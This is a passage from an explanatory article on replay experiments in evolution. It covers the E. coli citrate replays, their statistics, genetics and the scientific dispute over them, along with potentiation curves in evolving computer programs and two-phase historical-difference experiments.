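The researchers started every replay from a single clone that could not grow on citrate, even when the frozen sample also contained Cit+ cells. Any Cit+ cells that appeared during a replay must therefore have evolved the trait anew.

The first experiment followed the LTEE's daily routine, but in unshaken test tubes. The team picked three clones at random from each of eleven samples between generations 10,000 and 32,500. Each clone founded two populations, one through a variant with the other colour marker so that the team could detect cross-contamination. Six populations of the ancestor brought the total to 72. The team transferred them for 557 days, or about 3,700 generations, checked for cloudiness every day, and tested samples on citrate plates about every 250 generations. Four populations became Cit+, the earliest after 750 generations.

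The second experiment used the same clones and their marked variants, 68 strains in all, but without daily transfers. The researchers grew five cultures of each strain and spread the cells on plates where citrate was the only food. They watched the 340 plates for 59 days, long enough for slow-growing mutants to form colonies, and five plates produced Cit+ mutants. None of the clones that produced these mutants had done so in the first experiment.

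The third experiment was a much larger version of the second. It used 20 clones from each of 13 samples taken between generations 5,000 and 32,500, with ten cultures per clone, plus 200 cultures of the ancestor. Over 45 days, eight of the 2,800 cultures produced Cit+ mutants. Those eight cultures came from seven clones, with two from the same generation-20,000 clone.

| Source of the founding clone | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
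|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 0 of 6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 200 |
| Generations 5,000–15,000 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 600 |
| Generation 20,000 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | 2 of 200 |
| Generations 25,000–30,000 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 120 | 2 of 1,000 |
| Generations 30,500–31,500 | 2 of 18 | 0 of 90 | 2 of 400 |
| Generations 32,000–32,500 | 2 of 12 | 5 of 60 | 2 of 400 |
| Mean generation expected by chance | 24,917 | 26,382 | 22,571 |
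| Mean generation observed | 31,750 | 32,100 | 27,563 |
| P value | 0.0085 | 0.0007 | 0.0823 |

Altogether, 270 clones gave 17 independent mutants. These came from 13 clones, all from generation 20,000 or later.

### How strong is the statistical evidence?

The P values come from a randomisation test. Its null hypothesis is that every replicate had the same chance of success, whatever the generation of its founding clone. For each experiment, a computer dealt out the observed number of successes at random among all the replicates, calculated the mean generation of the clones that received them, and repeated this a million times. The P value is the share of these shuffles in which the mean was at least as late as the real one. (For the second experiment, Blount's thesis prints an expected mean of 28,382, but the numbers of plates give 26,382.)

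The largest experiment gave the weakest result, mainly because of the clone from generation 20,000 that succeeded twice. Eight mutants also provide little evidence, as a rough calculation shows. Of the 2,800 cultures, 2,000 came from generation 20,000 or later, so the probability that all eight successes would be among them by chance is (2,000/2,800)⁸, or about 7 per cent.

Blount and his co-authors therefore combined the three experiments. The Z-transformation method converts each P value into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, here about 2.39, 3.19 and 1.39. Their sum divided by √3 is 4.0, which gives a P value of roughly 0.00003. This result is hard to reconcile with the form of the rare-mutation hypothesis that gives every generation the same chance of evolving citrate use. The test is less informative about when the chance rose, or whether it rose in one step or several,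 because it compares only mean generations.

About 1.5 per cent of plates yielded citrate-using mutants in the second experiment but only 0.3 per cent in the third, although the procedures were similar. Nobody has explained the difference, but Blount suspects that small variations in procedure affect how often the mutants arise or survive. Such variations should not have created the trend, because early and late clones received the same treatment within each experiment.

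### Mutation rates

To measure the size of the effect, the team then tested seven of the successful clones again, in 280 new cultures, alongside 280 more cultures of the ancestor. When a fraction P₀ of cultures produces no mutants and each culture contains N cells, the mutation rate per cell is:

μ = −ln(P₀) / N

Two of the 280 cultures from successful clones produced mutants, and each culture held about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ cells. The estimated mutation rate is therefore about 6.6 × 10⁻¹³, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2.4 × 10⁻¹². A typical rate for a change at one letter of the genome is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, roughly 750 times higher.

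The ancestor produced no mutants among a total of 8.4 × 10¹² cells in these cultures and the third replay experiment. If three mutants had been expected, the chance of seeing none would have been 5 per cent, so dividing three by the number of cells gives an upper limit of 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ for the ancestor's mutation rate. On these figures, potentiation raised the rate at least about twofold, and may have raised it far more, since the ancestor's true rate could be anywhere below the limit. But the limit lies inside the confidence interval for the later clones' rate, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the replays.

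A general rise in mutation rate could have produced the same trend. The researchers ruled this out by measuring how often the same clones regained the ability to use arabinose, which requires a single-letter mutation. The rate was 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ in both the ancestor and the later clones.

Blount and his co-authors also concluded from the plates that the trait needed two mutations in addition to whatever had potentiated the clone, one before plating and one afterwards. Seven of the eight successful plates in the third experiment had several Cit+ colonies, and one had 137. Such clusters usually mean that a mutation occurred while the culture was still growing, so that many descendants of one cell already carried it when the researchers spread the plate. But the colonies took at least eight days to appear, whereas established Cit+ mutants form colonies in two, which suggested that the cells needed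 another mutation after plating.

### A silent gene next to an active promoter

Genome sequencing revealed the mutation that first produced the trait. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) compared 29 clones from Ara−3, nine of them Cit+. All nine had at least one extra copy of a 2,933-base-pair segment containing *citT*, the gene for the CitT transporter. The ancestor and the other clones had no extra copies.

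A gene is active only if the cell starts reading DNA at a stretch in front of the gene, called a promoter. The promoter that normally controls *citT* is inactive when oxygen is present. The duplication placed two copies of the segment end to end, which put one copy of *citT* behind the promoter of another gene, *rnk*. That promoter is active when oxygen is present, so the cell could now make a transporter it already had the gene for.

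To test whether this arrangement was sufficient, the team inserted the *rnk* promoter in front of *citT* in a potentiated clone that could not use citrate. The clone became weakly Cit+. It took more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate after the glucose ran out, far longer than the LTEE's daily transfers allow, and its growth was erratic. It still had an advantage of 1.0 per cent over its parent. In the converse test, 13 descendants of a Cit+ clone had lost the ability to use citrate, and all of them had also lost the duplication.

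Blount and colleagues divide the history of the trait into three stages. Potentiation made it accessible, actualization by the duplication produced it in a weak form, and refinement made it useful. Refinement included further copying of the segment, since the five earliest Cit+ genomes had between two and nine copies. When the team gave the potentiated clone many copies on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that multiplies inside the cell, the clone switched quickly from glucose to citrate and grew about as well as a clone from generation 33,000.

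The group later revised its view of one mutation, which activates *dctA*, the gene for a transporter that brings succinate back into the cell. One of the two Cit+ clones sequenced from generation 33,000 had this mutation. In 2012 the group doubted that it explained the expansion, because the other clone grew better without it. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018), Leon, D'Alton and colleagues instead treat it as the critical refinement. CitT must export succinate or a similar molecule for every citrate it imports, and recovering the succinate allows the exchange to continue.

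Full growth on citrate then increased the population several-fold, but the Cit− cells did not disappear. When Blount and his co-authors mixed the two types in proportions from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent, the Cit− share always moved towards about 1 per cent, probably because Cit− cells were better at competing for glucose. The citrate users also did not adapt well to citrate immediately. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* describes Cit+ populations that evolved for 2,500 further generations, some with citrate alone. They acquired many of the same kinds of mutation, but some showed apparent declines in fitness, and many cells in Cit+ cultures died.

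### Where potentiation arose

The sequences also showed that three clades, each a group of lineages descended from one common ancestor, had coexisted in Ara−3 for more than 10,000 generations before the trait appeared. The researchers identified the clade of most of the replay clones. In the clade where the trait originally evolved, 8 of 37 clones had produced Cit+ mutants, compared with only 2 of 97 and 2 of 55 in the other two. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if clade made no difference (P = 0.0003).

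Blount and colleagues inferred at least two potentiating mutations, one before the three clades separated and another in the successful clade. The evidence is good for the later mutation but weaker for the earlier one. In the two less successful clades, 4 of 152 clones (2.6 per cent) produced mutants. If the 60 clones from generations 5,000 to 15,000 were equally capable, there was still about a 20 per cent chance that none of them would produce any. Counting the ancestor's 480 cultures in the third replay and the later rate test as another 48 clones lowers that chance to about 6 per cent.

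Potentiation could work through an earlier change in the chromosome that made the duplication more likely, or through epistasis, in which earlier mutations made the duplication more effective once it occurred. The team tested for epistasis by putting the plasmid with *citT* into the ancestor and one clone from each clade. The clone from the successful clade grew rapidly and consistently on citrate. The other three grew poorly and after long delays, although they carried the same active gene.

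The Cit+ mutants from the replays and the rate tests did not support the first possibility. All 19 that the team examined had mutations affecting *citT*, but the mutations varied. Eight had duplications similar to the original, no two with the same boundaries. In six, a piece of mobile DNA had inserted nearby and supplied a promoter. Others had large duplications, an inversion or a deletion. If an earlier rearrangement had made one specific duplication likely, the same duplication should have recurred. The successful restarts thus consistently evolved the same trait through changes affecting the same gene, but the exact mutation differed.

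### Acetate, and a trait that was harmful for a time

Researchers later searching for the potentiating mutations found a link to acetate, which *E. coli* releases as it consumes glucose and can take up again afterwards. Erik Quandt studied the trait for his doctoral thesis, *Genetic and biochemical dissection of complex evolved traits in bacteria*. He and his colleagues found that several mutations in the lineage leading to Cit+ improved growth on acetate. One of these mutations, in the gene *gltA*, alters the central metabolic enzyme citrate synthase. When they removed it from the earliest known Cit+ clone, the *citT* duplication became highly harmful, because the cells took much longer to start growing after each transfer. According to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, adaptation to acetate released by other cells changed the bacteria's metabolism so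 that access to citrate became slightly beneficial.

Leon and colleagues then measured the effect of the first step throughout the population's history. They inserted one copy of *citT* with the *rnk* promoter into the chromosomes of the ancestor and 24 later clones, and competed each altered strain against a control that had received the same insert without *citT*. The insert raised fitness by 2.4 per cent in the genetic background where the trait had originally evolved, close to the 2.2 per cent they measured for the natural duplication. It raised the ancestor's fitness by about 1.0 per cent, though the evidence for any benefit was fairly weak (P = 0.033 in a one-sided test). The insert was harmful in 11 of the later clones, and in five of those it reduced fitness by more than 20 per cent.

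When they grouped neighbouring clones along the lineage that led to Cit+, the effect fell and then recovered:

| Clones | Effect of active *citT* on fitness | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor and two early clones | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| Generations 10,000–20,000 | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| Generations 25,000–27,000 | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| Generation 29,000 onwards | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

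This history is more complicated than the one the replays had suggested. The ancestor could already gain slightly from the first step, so potentiation did not simply build up from nothing. Mutations that helped the bacteria on glucose later blocked the path, and further mutations reopened it. A mutation in *nadR* is one possible cause of the block, since it arose on the branch where the first step's effect turned negative and probably alters the chemical balance of metabolism. All twelve populations have mutations in that gene, so the same block may have arisen in others.

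The competition also changed. Suppose that a Cit+ lineage has an advantage of 2 per cent over the common type, while a rival with a better mutation for glucose has 10 per cent. In the time the common type takes to double 100 times, the rival will grow by a factor of 2⁸, or 256, relative to the Cit+ lineage. The Cit+ lineage will probably die out before it gains a mutation that improves its use of citrate. Leon and colleagues compared their measurements with models of the typical benefit of successful mutations at each stage of the LTEE. Early on, the benefit of active *citT* was average at best. By generation 29,000, large improvements on glucose had become scarce, and the first step towards using citrate was among the best mutations still available.

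They also tested whether the other lineages in the flask had made Cit+ more advantageous at that moment. When they mixed altered and control cells into the population from generation 31,000, at 1 per cent of the total, the advantage was 0.9 per cent rather than 2.4 per cent. The other lineages therefore did not help the new trait, even if acetate from other cells had shaped the earlier evolution of the Cit+ lineage.

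These results change the interpretation of the replays, because a restart can succeed more often when the necessary mutation occurs more often, when it has a stronger effect, or when its carriers are more likely to survive. Success in the first replay experiment, which had daily transfers and competition for glucose, depended on all three. The two plate experiments mostly removed the competition. This may be why a clone from generation 20,000 succeeded twice on plates, even though the same trait would have reduced the main lineage's fitness in the flask at that time. The "mutation rate to Cit+" that Blount and his co-authors reported is the rate of producing cells that grow well enough on citrate to form a visible colony.

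### The objection from direct selection

In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) of the University of Idaho challenged the idea that citrate use needed a special history to evolve. They started from Hall's earlier Cit+ mutant, which he had obtained by accident in about two weeks while trying to select bacteria that could eat a different substance. The Idaho group suspected that Lenski had waited 15 years because of the LTEE's conditions rather than any missing mutations.

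Van Hofwegen and colleagues used direct selection, in which only the desired mutant can grow. Some cultures had citrate as their only food. Others also had enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations, after which the cells had only citrate until the next weekly transfer. From several strains they isolated 46 independent Cit+ mutants. They reported that the first relevant mutations appeared in as few as 12 generations and the refined trait within 100. A strain without *citT* never evolved the trait, and the four mutants they sequenced had extra copies of *citT* and *dctA* and a new promoter controlling *citT*. They concluded that the trait's rarity in the LTEE was an artefact of the experimental conditions. They also disputed that the Cit+ bacteria were becoming a new species, but that question does not affect the replay results.

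Most of their mutants came from K-12, a different laboratory strain from the B strain that Lenski used, but they also list six mutants of the LTEE's own ancestor, all dated to day 63. One of these six arose in a medium with the LTEE's concentrations of glucose and citrate. The main difference from the LTEE was that they transferred the cells every week instead of every day. The ancestor could therefore evolve the trait within about nine weeks, without 20,000 generations of prior evolution.

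Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, proposed intermittent selection as an alternative explanation to historical contingency. Extra copies of a gene arise often in bacteria and are easily lost. In the LTEE, cells with more copies of *citT* might gain a small advantage in the hours after the glucose runs out, then lose that advantage when the next transfer brings fresh glucose. With a week between transfers, such cells have much longer to multiply, and each additional copy is another chance for *citT* to land behind an active promoter.

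### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Leon and colleagues accept that Cit+ mutants arise quickly when cells starve in the presence of citrate, but they reply that starvation removes the obstacles they had measured. If cells without the trait cannot grow at all, a longer delay before growing on glucose does not disadvantage the mutant, and no rivals are improving on glucose. In the LTEE, cells go without growth for only about 16 to 18 hours a day, and a lineage that starts slowly after the next transfer falls behind. Active *citT* should therefore help almost any strain in the Idaho experiments, even one that it would harm in the LTEE.

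That reply works well for the first replay experiment, but less well for the other two, which also used plates with citrate as the only food. On those plates, 8.4 × 10¹² ancestral cells yielded no citrate users, while later clones yielded some. The ancestor likely failed because cells on a plate have to produce a colony with little further growth, whereas the Idaho group's weekly cycles let cells keep growing and accumulate one mutation after another. Running clones from different generations of Ara−3 through the weekly protocol would show whether the earlier mutations still make a difference there.

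Minnich and Hovde (2025) restate the critics' case in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, stressing the difference between the two strains. K-12 activates *dctA* by itself when it senses succinate. The B strain cannot, because five letters are missing from its gene for the sensor, *dcuS*, so it needs an extra mutation to switch *dctA* on. Minnich and Hovde estimate the chance of activating *citT* at about 10⁻⁵ and of the *dctA* mutation at about 10⁻⁹, which gives 10⁻¹⁴ for both, and argue that 33,000 generations supplied about 10¹⁴ cells. They conclude that "Gould's theory may be true, just not in this circumstance."

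The calculation is inconclusive. Early in the LTEE, a flask held about 5 × 10⁸ cells at the end of a day, so 33,000 generations come to about 2.5 × 10¹² cells per population and 3 × 10¹³ for all twelve. At a probability of 10⁻¹⁴, the expected number of successes among the twelve is about 0.3, so one success would be unremarkable. But this explanation is the rare-mutation hypothesis, which predicts that early and late restarts succeed equally often. The calculation also multiplies the probabilities as if both mutations had to occur in the same cell at the same time. In Ara−3, weak Cit+ cells had persisted for some 1,500 generations before the population expanded, which gave the refining mutation many more chances to occur.

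The point about strains is stronger, but it supports contingency in Beatty's causal-dependence sense. If K-12 would have evolved the trait quickly in all twelve flasks, as Minnich and Hovde expect, then the outcome depended on a deletion that the B strain had acquired before the LTEE began in 1988. Growing twelve K-12 populations under the LTEE's daily routine would test their prediction.

The two sides agree on much of the genetics, as the title of The Scientist's *Similar Data, Different Conclusions* suggests. Both find that the trait requires active *citT* and works well only with active *dctA*. The Idaho experiments refute any claim that the ancestor needed a long and special history to become Cit+. But Van Hofwegen and colleagues changed the selection regime and started from laboratory strains, so their results don't rule out that, with daily transfers and competition for glucose, the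 chance of becoming Cit+ depended on which mutations a lineage already had. Only the replays compared clones from different points in one population's history under the same conditions, and the later clones became Cit+ more often.

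## Replays of other outcomes in microbes and evolving programs

In the citrate replays, the researchers counted how often one new trait evolved again. Restarts can also show which of two competing lineages had better prospects, or whether an extinction was likely. With evolving computer programs, researchers can restart a population many times from every generation of its history, which is far beyond what is practical with bacteria.

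### How the less fit bacteria won

By generation 500, one LTEE population contained several competing types. One type had beneficial mutations in *topA* and in the genes for using ribose, and its descendants took over between generations 1,000 and 1,500. For *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011) revived the generation-500 sample and chose two clones of these eventual winners and two of the eventual losers. All four were 13 to 23 per cent fitter than the ancestor, but the winners were about 6.3 per cent less fit than the losers, a disadvantage that would have driven them extinct within about 350 generations.

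The winners might have been lucky to gain an unusually good mutation in time, or they might have been better placed to gain such mutations. If they were better placed, they should catch up in most restarts. The team founded ten populations from each of the four clones and evolved them for 883 generations, about as long as the two types had coexisted. Each population began as an equal mixture of two versions of one clone that differed only in a colour marker. If one colour started to take over, a beneficial mutation was spreading among cells of that colour, and the speed of the change indicated how beneficial the mutation was.

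The first mutation to spread raised the winners' fitness by about 1.8 percentage points more than the losers', but the winners were still about 4.5 per cent less fit. By the end of the experiment, after further mutations, the winners' descendants were 2.1 per cent fitter on average (P = 0.024). Some of the losers' descendants could beat some of the winners', so the original result was likely but not inevitable. The comparison rests on only two clones of each type, regardless of how many populations the team founded from each.

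The gene *spoT* was part of the explanation. Woods and colleagues found *spoT* mutations in 6 of 20 clones from the winners' populations and in none of 20 from the losers' (P = 0.02). They then inserted the *spoT* mutation that had spread in the original population into one clone of each type. It greatly increased the winner's fitness but had no significant effect on the loser's. The winners and losers also had different *topA* mutations, which changed adjacent amino acids. When the team put the losers' *topA* mutation into the ancestor, it removed most or all of the benefit of the *spoT* mutation. The mutations that gave the losers their early lead therefore left them with little or no benefit from one of the best later improvements. Most of the winners' clones had no *spoT* mutation, so other interactions probably contributed too.

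### An extinction that did not happen again

Cit− cells lived alongside the citrate-using Cit+ cells for more than 10,000 generations, then disappeared between generations 43,500 and 44,000. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, suspected that the Cit+ cells had become better competitors and driven the Cit− cells extinct. If so, the Cit+ cells responsible should already have been well established in the sample from generation 43,500, because a beneficial mutation takes hundreds of generations to spread in the LTEE. Cit− cells should then have gone extinct again in most restarts from that sample, but survived in most restarts from generation 40,000.

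The team founded 20 populations from each sample and evolved them for 500 generations. The Cit− lineage survived in all 40. It also survived in a single population restarted from generation 43,000 and evolved for 2,500 generations. Twenty survivals in 20 restarts make an extinction probability above about 14 per cent implausible (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Extinction was therefore not the usual outcome from generation 43,500, though 20 restarts are too few to establish that it was extremely rare.

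These restarts could have missed a powerful Cit+ mutation that arose only after the last sample, but a second experiment made this unlikely. The team added a Cit− clone from generation 43,000 to Cit+ clones and whole populations taken after the extinction. It established itself in all of them, so the Cit+ cells had not become able to exclude it. Among Cit+ clones, the added cells multiplied about 1,000-fold in a week when they started rare, and declined to the same level when they started common. Bad luck in the daily transfers cannot explain the extinction either, because the flask held more than ten million Cit− cells at the end of each day and the chance of transferring none of them was less than 1 in 10⁴³⁰⁰⁰.

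Turner and colleagues inferred by elimination that a rare accident, such as soap left in a flask or a problem with the water, had killed the Cit− cells, but they have no direct evidence of one. Restarts from a frozen sample will not reproduce such a disturbance, because it comes from outside the population. The team decided to keep the long restart, in which the extinction had not happened, going as a thirteenth LTEE population so that they could compare the two histories. In the original population, some Cit+ cells seemed to be moving into the vacant niche by generation 50,000, since the added Cit− clone reached only about a tenth of its usual density there.

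### A virus that depended on its host's mutations

Bacteriophage λ is a virus that infects *E. coli* through LamB, a protein on the surface of the cell. In *Repeatability and contingency in the evolution of a key innovation in phage lambda*, Meyer, Dobias and colleagues (2012) studied how λ evolved to enter through a different protein, OmpF. The virus first gained mutations in J, the protein it uses to recognise its host. These improved its use of LamB and made it possible for later mutations to let it use OmpF. The later mutations arose only after the bacteria had evolved to make less LamB, and certain other mutations in the bacteria prevented λ from evolving to use OmpF.

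Gupta, Zaman and colleagues (2022), in *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes*, predicted that λ would evolve the new ability later if the bacteria were resistant from the start. They started 12 populations with the ancestral bacteria and 12 with bacteria that were already resistant because of a mutation in the gene *malT*. The virus evolved to use OmpF in 3 of the first 12 populations and in none of the others. It also gained fewer mutations with the resistant bacteria over the same time. Gupta and colleagues explain that λ first needs a period of evolution on susceptible bacteria, which it did not get when the bacteria were already resistant.

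Three successes in one group and none in the other is weak evidence by itself. If the host made no difference, all three would fall in the same group about 22 per cent of the time. But the lower number of mutations also fits the explanation. If the explanation is right, the same host mutation can help or hinder the virus depending on when it occurs. Desjardins counts this kind of dependence on order as a form of path dependence.

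### The potentiation curve

Frozen samples from the LTEE are 500 generations apart, so restarts can only place a change within a wide interval. Computer programs that evolve do not have this limitation. In evolutionary computing, programs reproduce with random mutations, and those that do better at a task tend to leave more offspring. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, set out a procedure for such systems in five steps:

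1. Choose an outcome and a population in which it occurred.
2. Record the state of that population at several times.
3. Restart evolution many times from each record, with a new seed for each restart.
4. Measure the outcome of every restart.
5. Compare the results to find when the outcome became more or less likely.

The method is most useful for rare outcomes. If 50 out of 50 populations solve a problem, success does not depend on anything unusual in one population's history, so there is little to learn from restarts. Recording can also take far fewer resources with programs than in a laboratory, because an experimenter can run many populations without saving their histories, pick an interesting one, and repeat it exactly from the same seed while saving every generation.

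To demonstrate the method, Ferguson and Lalejini evolved 1,000 populations of 500 programs each for 200 generations. The task was to classify a whole number as small (below 1,000), large (above 2,000) or neither. A program's fitness was the percentage of 100 training cases it got right. In 529 populations, the best program reached exactly 75 per cent. Only three populations produced a program that passed every training case and 1,000 further cases. Ferguson and Lalejini restarted each of these three populations 100 times from every generation up to when its solution appeared, about 37,000 restarts in all. A potentiation curve plots the share of restarts that succeeded against the starting generation.

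In Population A, the best fitness rose from 48 to 75 per cent at generation 28, but the chance that a restart would succeed barely changed. At generation 39 that chance jumped from 1 to 40 per cent while the best fitness stayed at 75. By generation 57 almost every restart succeeded, although the original population took another 18 generations to find its solution. In Population B, the chance rose from 5 to 62 per cent at generation 93, when the best fitness rose from 75 to 76. Anyone tracking only fitness would have missed the jump in Population A and probably thought the one in Population B unimportant.

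Both jumps are too large to be sampling error, since the standard error with 100 restarts is at most 5 percentage points. Population B's curve also fluctuated between 0 and 13 per cent before its jump, but much of this could be noise. If the true chance had been a constant 5 per cent, 100 restarts would have given between 1 and 10 successes about 98 per cent of the time.

Every restart ended at generation 200, however late it began, so the chance of success at any moment is the average of its possible values one generation later, weighted by their probabilities. A change that was bound to happen cannot raise the chance of success, because restarts from before the change would have gone through it too. The same rule limits how probable the decisive event in Population A was. If an event with probability q raised the chance of success to 40 per cent, the chance beforehand was at least 0.4q.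 That earlier chance was only about 1 per cent, so q was at most about 2.5 per cent, or somewhat more if 1 per cent is an underestimate.

The curve must also reach 100 per cent in any population that the experimenter chose because it succeeded, so an overall rise is expected. The new information is when the rises happened and how sudden they were.

In Population C, the chance of success fell substantially at times. It did not increase as the best fitness passed 75 per cent. Fitness then stayed at 99 per cent until generation 170, when a change made success likely and produced the solution almost at once. Ferguson and Lalejini conclude that a population's potential can decrease as it evolves. Some of the decrease may only reflect the time remaining, because a restart from generation 169 had 31 generations left and one from generation 50 had 150. The first citrate experiment avoided this problem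 by running every restart for about 3,700 generations, but it therefore measured the chance of success within a fixed period rather than by a fixed date. Running Population C's restarts both ways would show how much of the fall came from the population itself.

### Narrowing the window

Restarting from every generation of a long history usually takes too many resources. Ferguson and Lalejini recommend restarting first from widely spaced points, finding the interval with the largest change, and then restarting from closer points within it. The experimenter can repeat this until the interval is short enough to examine each event in it.

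*Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms* (Ferguson and Ofria, 2023) had already used this approach in Avida, a system in which self-copying programs mutate and compete for processing time. Programs were rewarded for following a path with left and right turns. A number signalled each kind of turn, but the numbers were random and differed between programs, so the best strategy was for a program to learn during its lifetime which number meant left. After about 3,600 generations, 16 of 200 populations had evolved this ability.

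They chose four successful populations and traced the line of descent from the ancestor to the most common program at the end. Each step in the line is a genetic change between parent and offspring. They ran 50 restarts from every 50th step up to the 1,000th, then 50 from each step in the interval where the chance of learning had risen most. For a 50-step interval, this takes about 3,500 restarts per lineage, instead of the 50,000 needed to test all 1,000 steps.

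In one lineage, a single harmful mutation at step 279 raised the chance of evolving learning by 64 percentage points. The program had relied on one number being smaller than the other, which was true only half the time. The mutation replaced this with a test of whether two numbers were equal. The change disrupted the program's behaviour and lowered its fitness, but a mutation at step 285 combined with it to raise fitness well above the earlier level. Learning appeared at step 305.

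Harmful mutations with such effects seem to be uncommon. In *An Empirical Analysis of Historical Contingency in Evolution*, Ferguson (2024) repeated the experiment with a harder version of the task, in which 50 of 4,000 populations evolved learning. In each successful lineage, the step with the largest effect raised the chance of learning by 20 to 88 percentage points. Of these 50 steps, 28 had no significant effect on fitness, 21 increased it, and one reduced it by less than 1 per cent. Only seven changed the program's general strategy. Ferguson found no reliable way to recognise such a step when it occurred.

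The smallest of these gains may be noise. With 50 restarts per step, the difference between two neighbouring estimates has a standard error of about 10 points when the true chance is near one half. The largest of 50 such differences would usually exceed 20 points even if the true chance had stayed the same. A second set of restarts on either side of the chosen step would correct for this. Noise cannot plausibly explain gains of 64 or 88 points.

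Successive narrowing can also miss a brief change. If the chance of success rises and falls again between two of the first starting points, replays from both will give similar results, and the experimenter will have no reason to look between them.

### Separating simultaneous changes

Even restarting from consecutive generations may not identify a single cause. In Population B, the lineage that produced the solution gained two mutations at the decisive generation. To separate their effects, Ferguson and Lalejini propose an engineered replay, which starts from a state that never existed in the original history. An experimenter would make one version with only the first mutation and another with only the second, then restart evolution from each. Suppose the chance of success is 5 per cent with neither mutation and 62 per cent with both. If the first mutation alone gives about 62 per cent and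 the second alone gives 5, the first was responsible. If each alone gives 5 per cent, the increase requires both, which is a form of epistasis.

Ferguson had already run tests of this kind in Avida. Of the 50 steps with the largest effects, 20 contained more than one mutation. A step with N mutations has 2ᴺ combinations, so a step with five mutations needs 1,600 restarts at 50 restarts per combination. In 14 of the 20, one mutation accounted for the higher chance of evolving learning. In two, each of two mutations was lethal alone, but together they produced a working program with a higher chance. In another two, several mutations each raised the chance independently, and in the last two the restarts did not identify a cause.

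Population A needs a different explanation, because the lineage that produced its solution had no mutation at generation 39. Perhaps the important program already existed and left enough offspring in that generation that it was unlikely to die out. An experimenter could test this by adding copies of that program to the population from generation 38 and restarting evolution from there.

### What the starting sample leaves out

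Ferguson and Lalejini restarted their three populations from complete copies, with every program present in its original numbers. Most other experiments restart from less than the full population. In *Summarizing Populations*, Escondo and Ferguson (2026) compared the alternatives in about 176 million restarts on NK landscapes. Relative to complete copies, restarts from the most common genotype underestimated potentiation on average, because a promising new type is usually rare at first and these restarts leave it out. Restarts from the ancestors of the eventual winner overestimated potentiation, because they fill the population with a type that may have been rare and close to extinction. Random samples gave slightly low estimates on average, and the estimates varied more when the samples were smaller.

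This matters for the harmful Avida mutation. Ferguson and Ofria started each restart with a single program from the successful lineage, so the mutated program did not have to compete with its fitter relatives. They also excluded restarts in which the population died out before reproducing. In the original population, which could hold 3,600 programs, the mutation could easily have been lost. The 64-point gain therefore measures how much the mutation improved the prospects of a lineage that had it. The prospects of the whole population probably improved much less when the mutation first occurred.

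### Limits of the method

Replays are retrospective, so if no population has yet solved a problem, restarts will probably fail from every starting point and the curve will stay at zero. Ferguson and Lalejini also rule out using replays to steer a search while it is running, because estimating a population's prospects means running it to the end many times, which takes longer than letting it finish once. In slow systems, running enough restarts can take too long, and large populations may need too much storage to save in full.

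Nobody yet knows how far the results generalise. An event that made success likely in one population might not do so in another, and the three populations in the demonstration had quite different curves. Bacteria may also show smaller jumps than programs. Ferguson estimates that an Avida program of 100 instructions has about 9,000 possible single mutations, whereas *E. coli* has more than 13 million possible single-letter changes, so any particular mutation is much less likely in the bacterium.

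Most of the evidence also comes from populations that succeeded. Ferguson replayed ten Avida lineages that had not evolved learning. In seven, the chance of evolving learning never exceeded 6 per cent at the points tested, but in one it reached 46 per cent before falling.

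## Two-phase experiments that separate adaptation, chance and history

In the first phase of a historical difference experiment, populations acquire different histories. In the second, they all evolve under the same conditions. If they still differ at the end, the experimenter has to work out how much of the difference comes from the first phase, because even identical populations would have diverged by chance in the second.

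### From glucose to maltose

Michael Travisano, Judith Mongold, Albert Bennett and Richard Lenski published the best-known version in 1995 as *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution*. They took one clone from each of the twelve LTEE populations at generation 2,000, when the populations had nearly equal fitness on glucose but not on maltose. Each clone founded three populations, and all 36 evolved for 1,000 generations on maltose.

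Fitness on maltose rose most in the populations where it had started lowest, and by the end the populations had similar fitness whichever clone they came from. In their review of such experiments, *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, Smith, Smith and colleagues (2022) note that the earlier differences had shrunk but not disappeared. By contrast, the differences in cell size that the clones had evolved in their first 2,000 generations largely lasted through the second phase. Cell size was only weakly correlated with fitness.

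Selection probably explains the contrast. A population with low fitness on maltose has many ways to improve, so it tends to catch up. If cells of different sizes grow about equally well, selection doesn't make their sizes converge.

### A model with three sources of variation

To separate the effects, Travisano and colleagues measured each population several times and used a nested model:

y_ijk = μ + h_i + c_ij + e_ijk

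Here y_ijk is measurement k of replicate population j from ancestor i, and μ is the overall mean. The term h_i is the average difference between the descendants of ancestor i and that mean, c_ij is the difference between replicate j and the average for all replicates from ancestor i, and e_ijk is measurement error.

Adaptation is the change in the mean, μ, between the start and end of the second phase. History is the variance of the h terms, σ²_h, and chance is the variance of the c terms, σ²_c. For a trait such as cell size, the change in μ counts as adaptation in this model but may be a by-product of selection on something else.

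The design needs several ancestors and several replicates of each, as Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*. Many replicates of one ancestor can measure the effect of chance but not that of history. With one replicate from each of many ancestors, the effects of history and chance cannot be separated. A study of neural networks could run a long first phase of training (pre-training) with several seeds, then train each resulting network on a new task (fine-tuning) with several more seeds.

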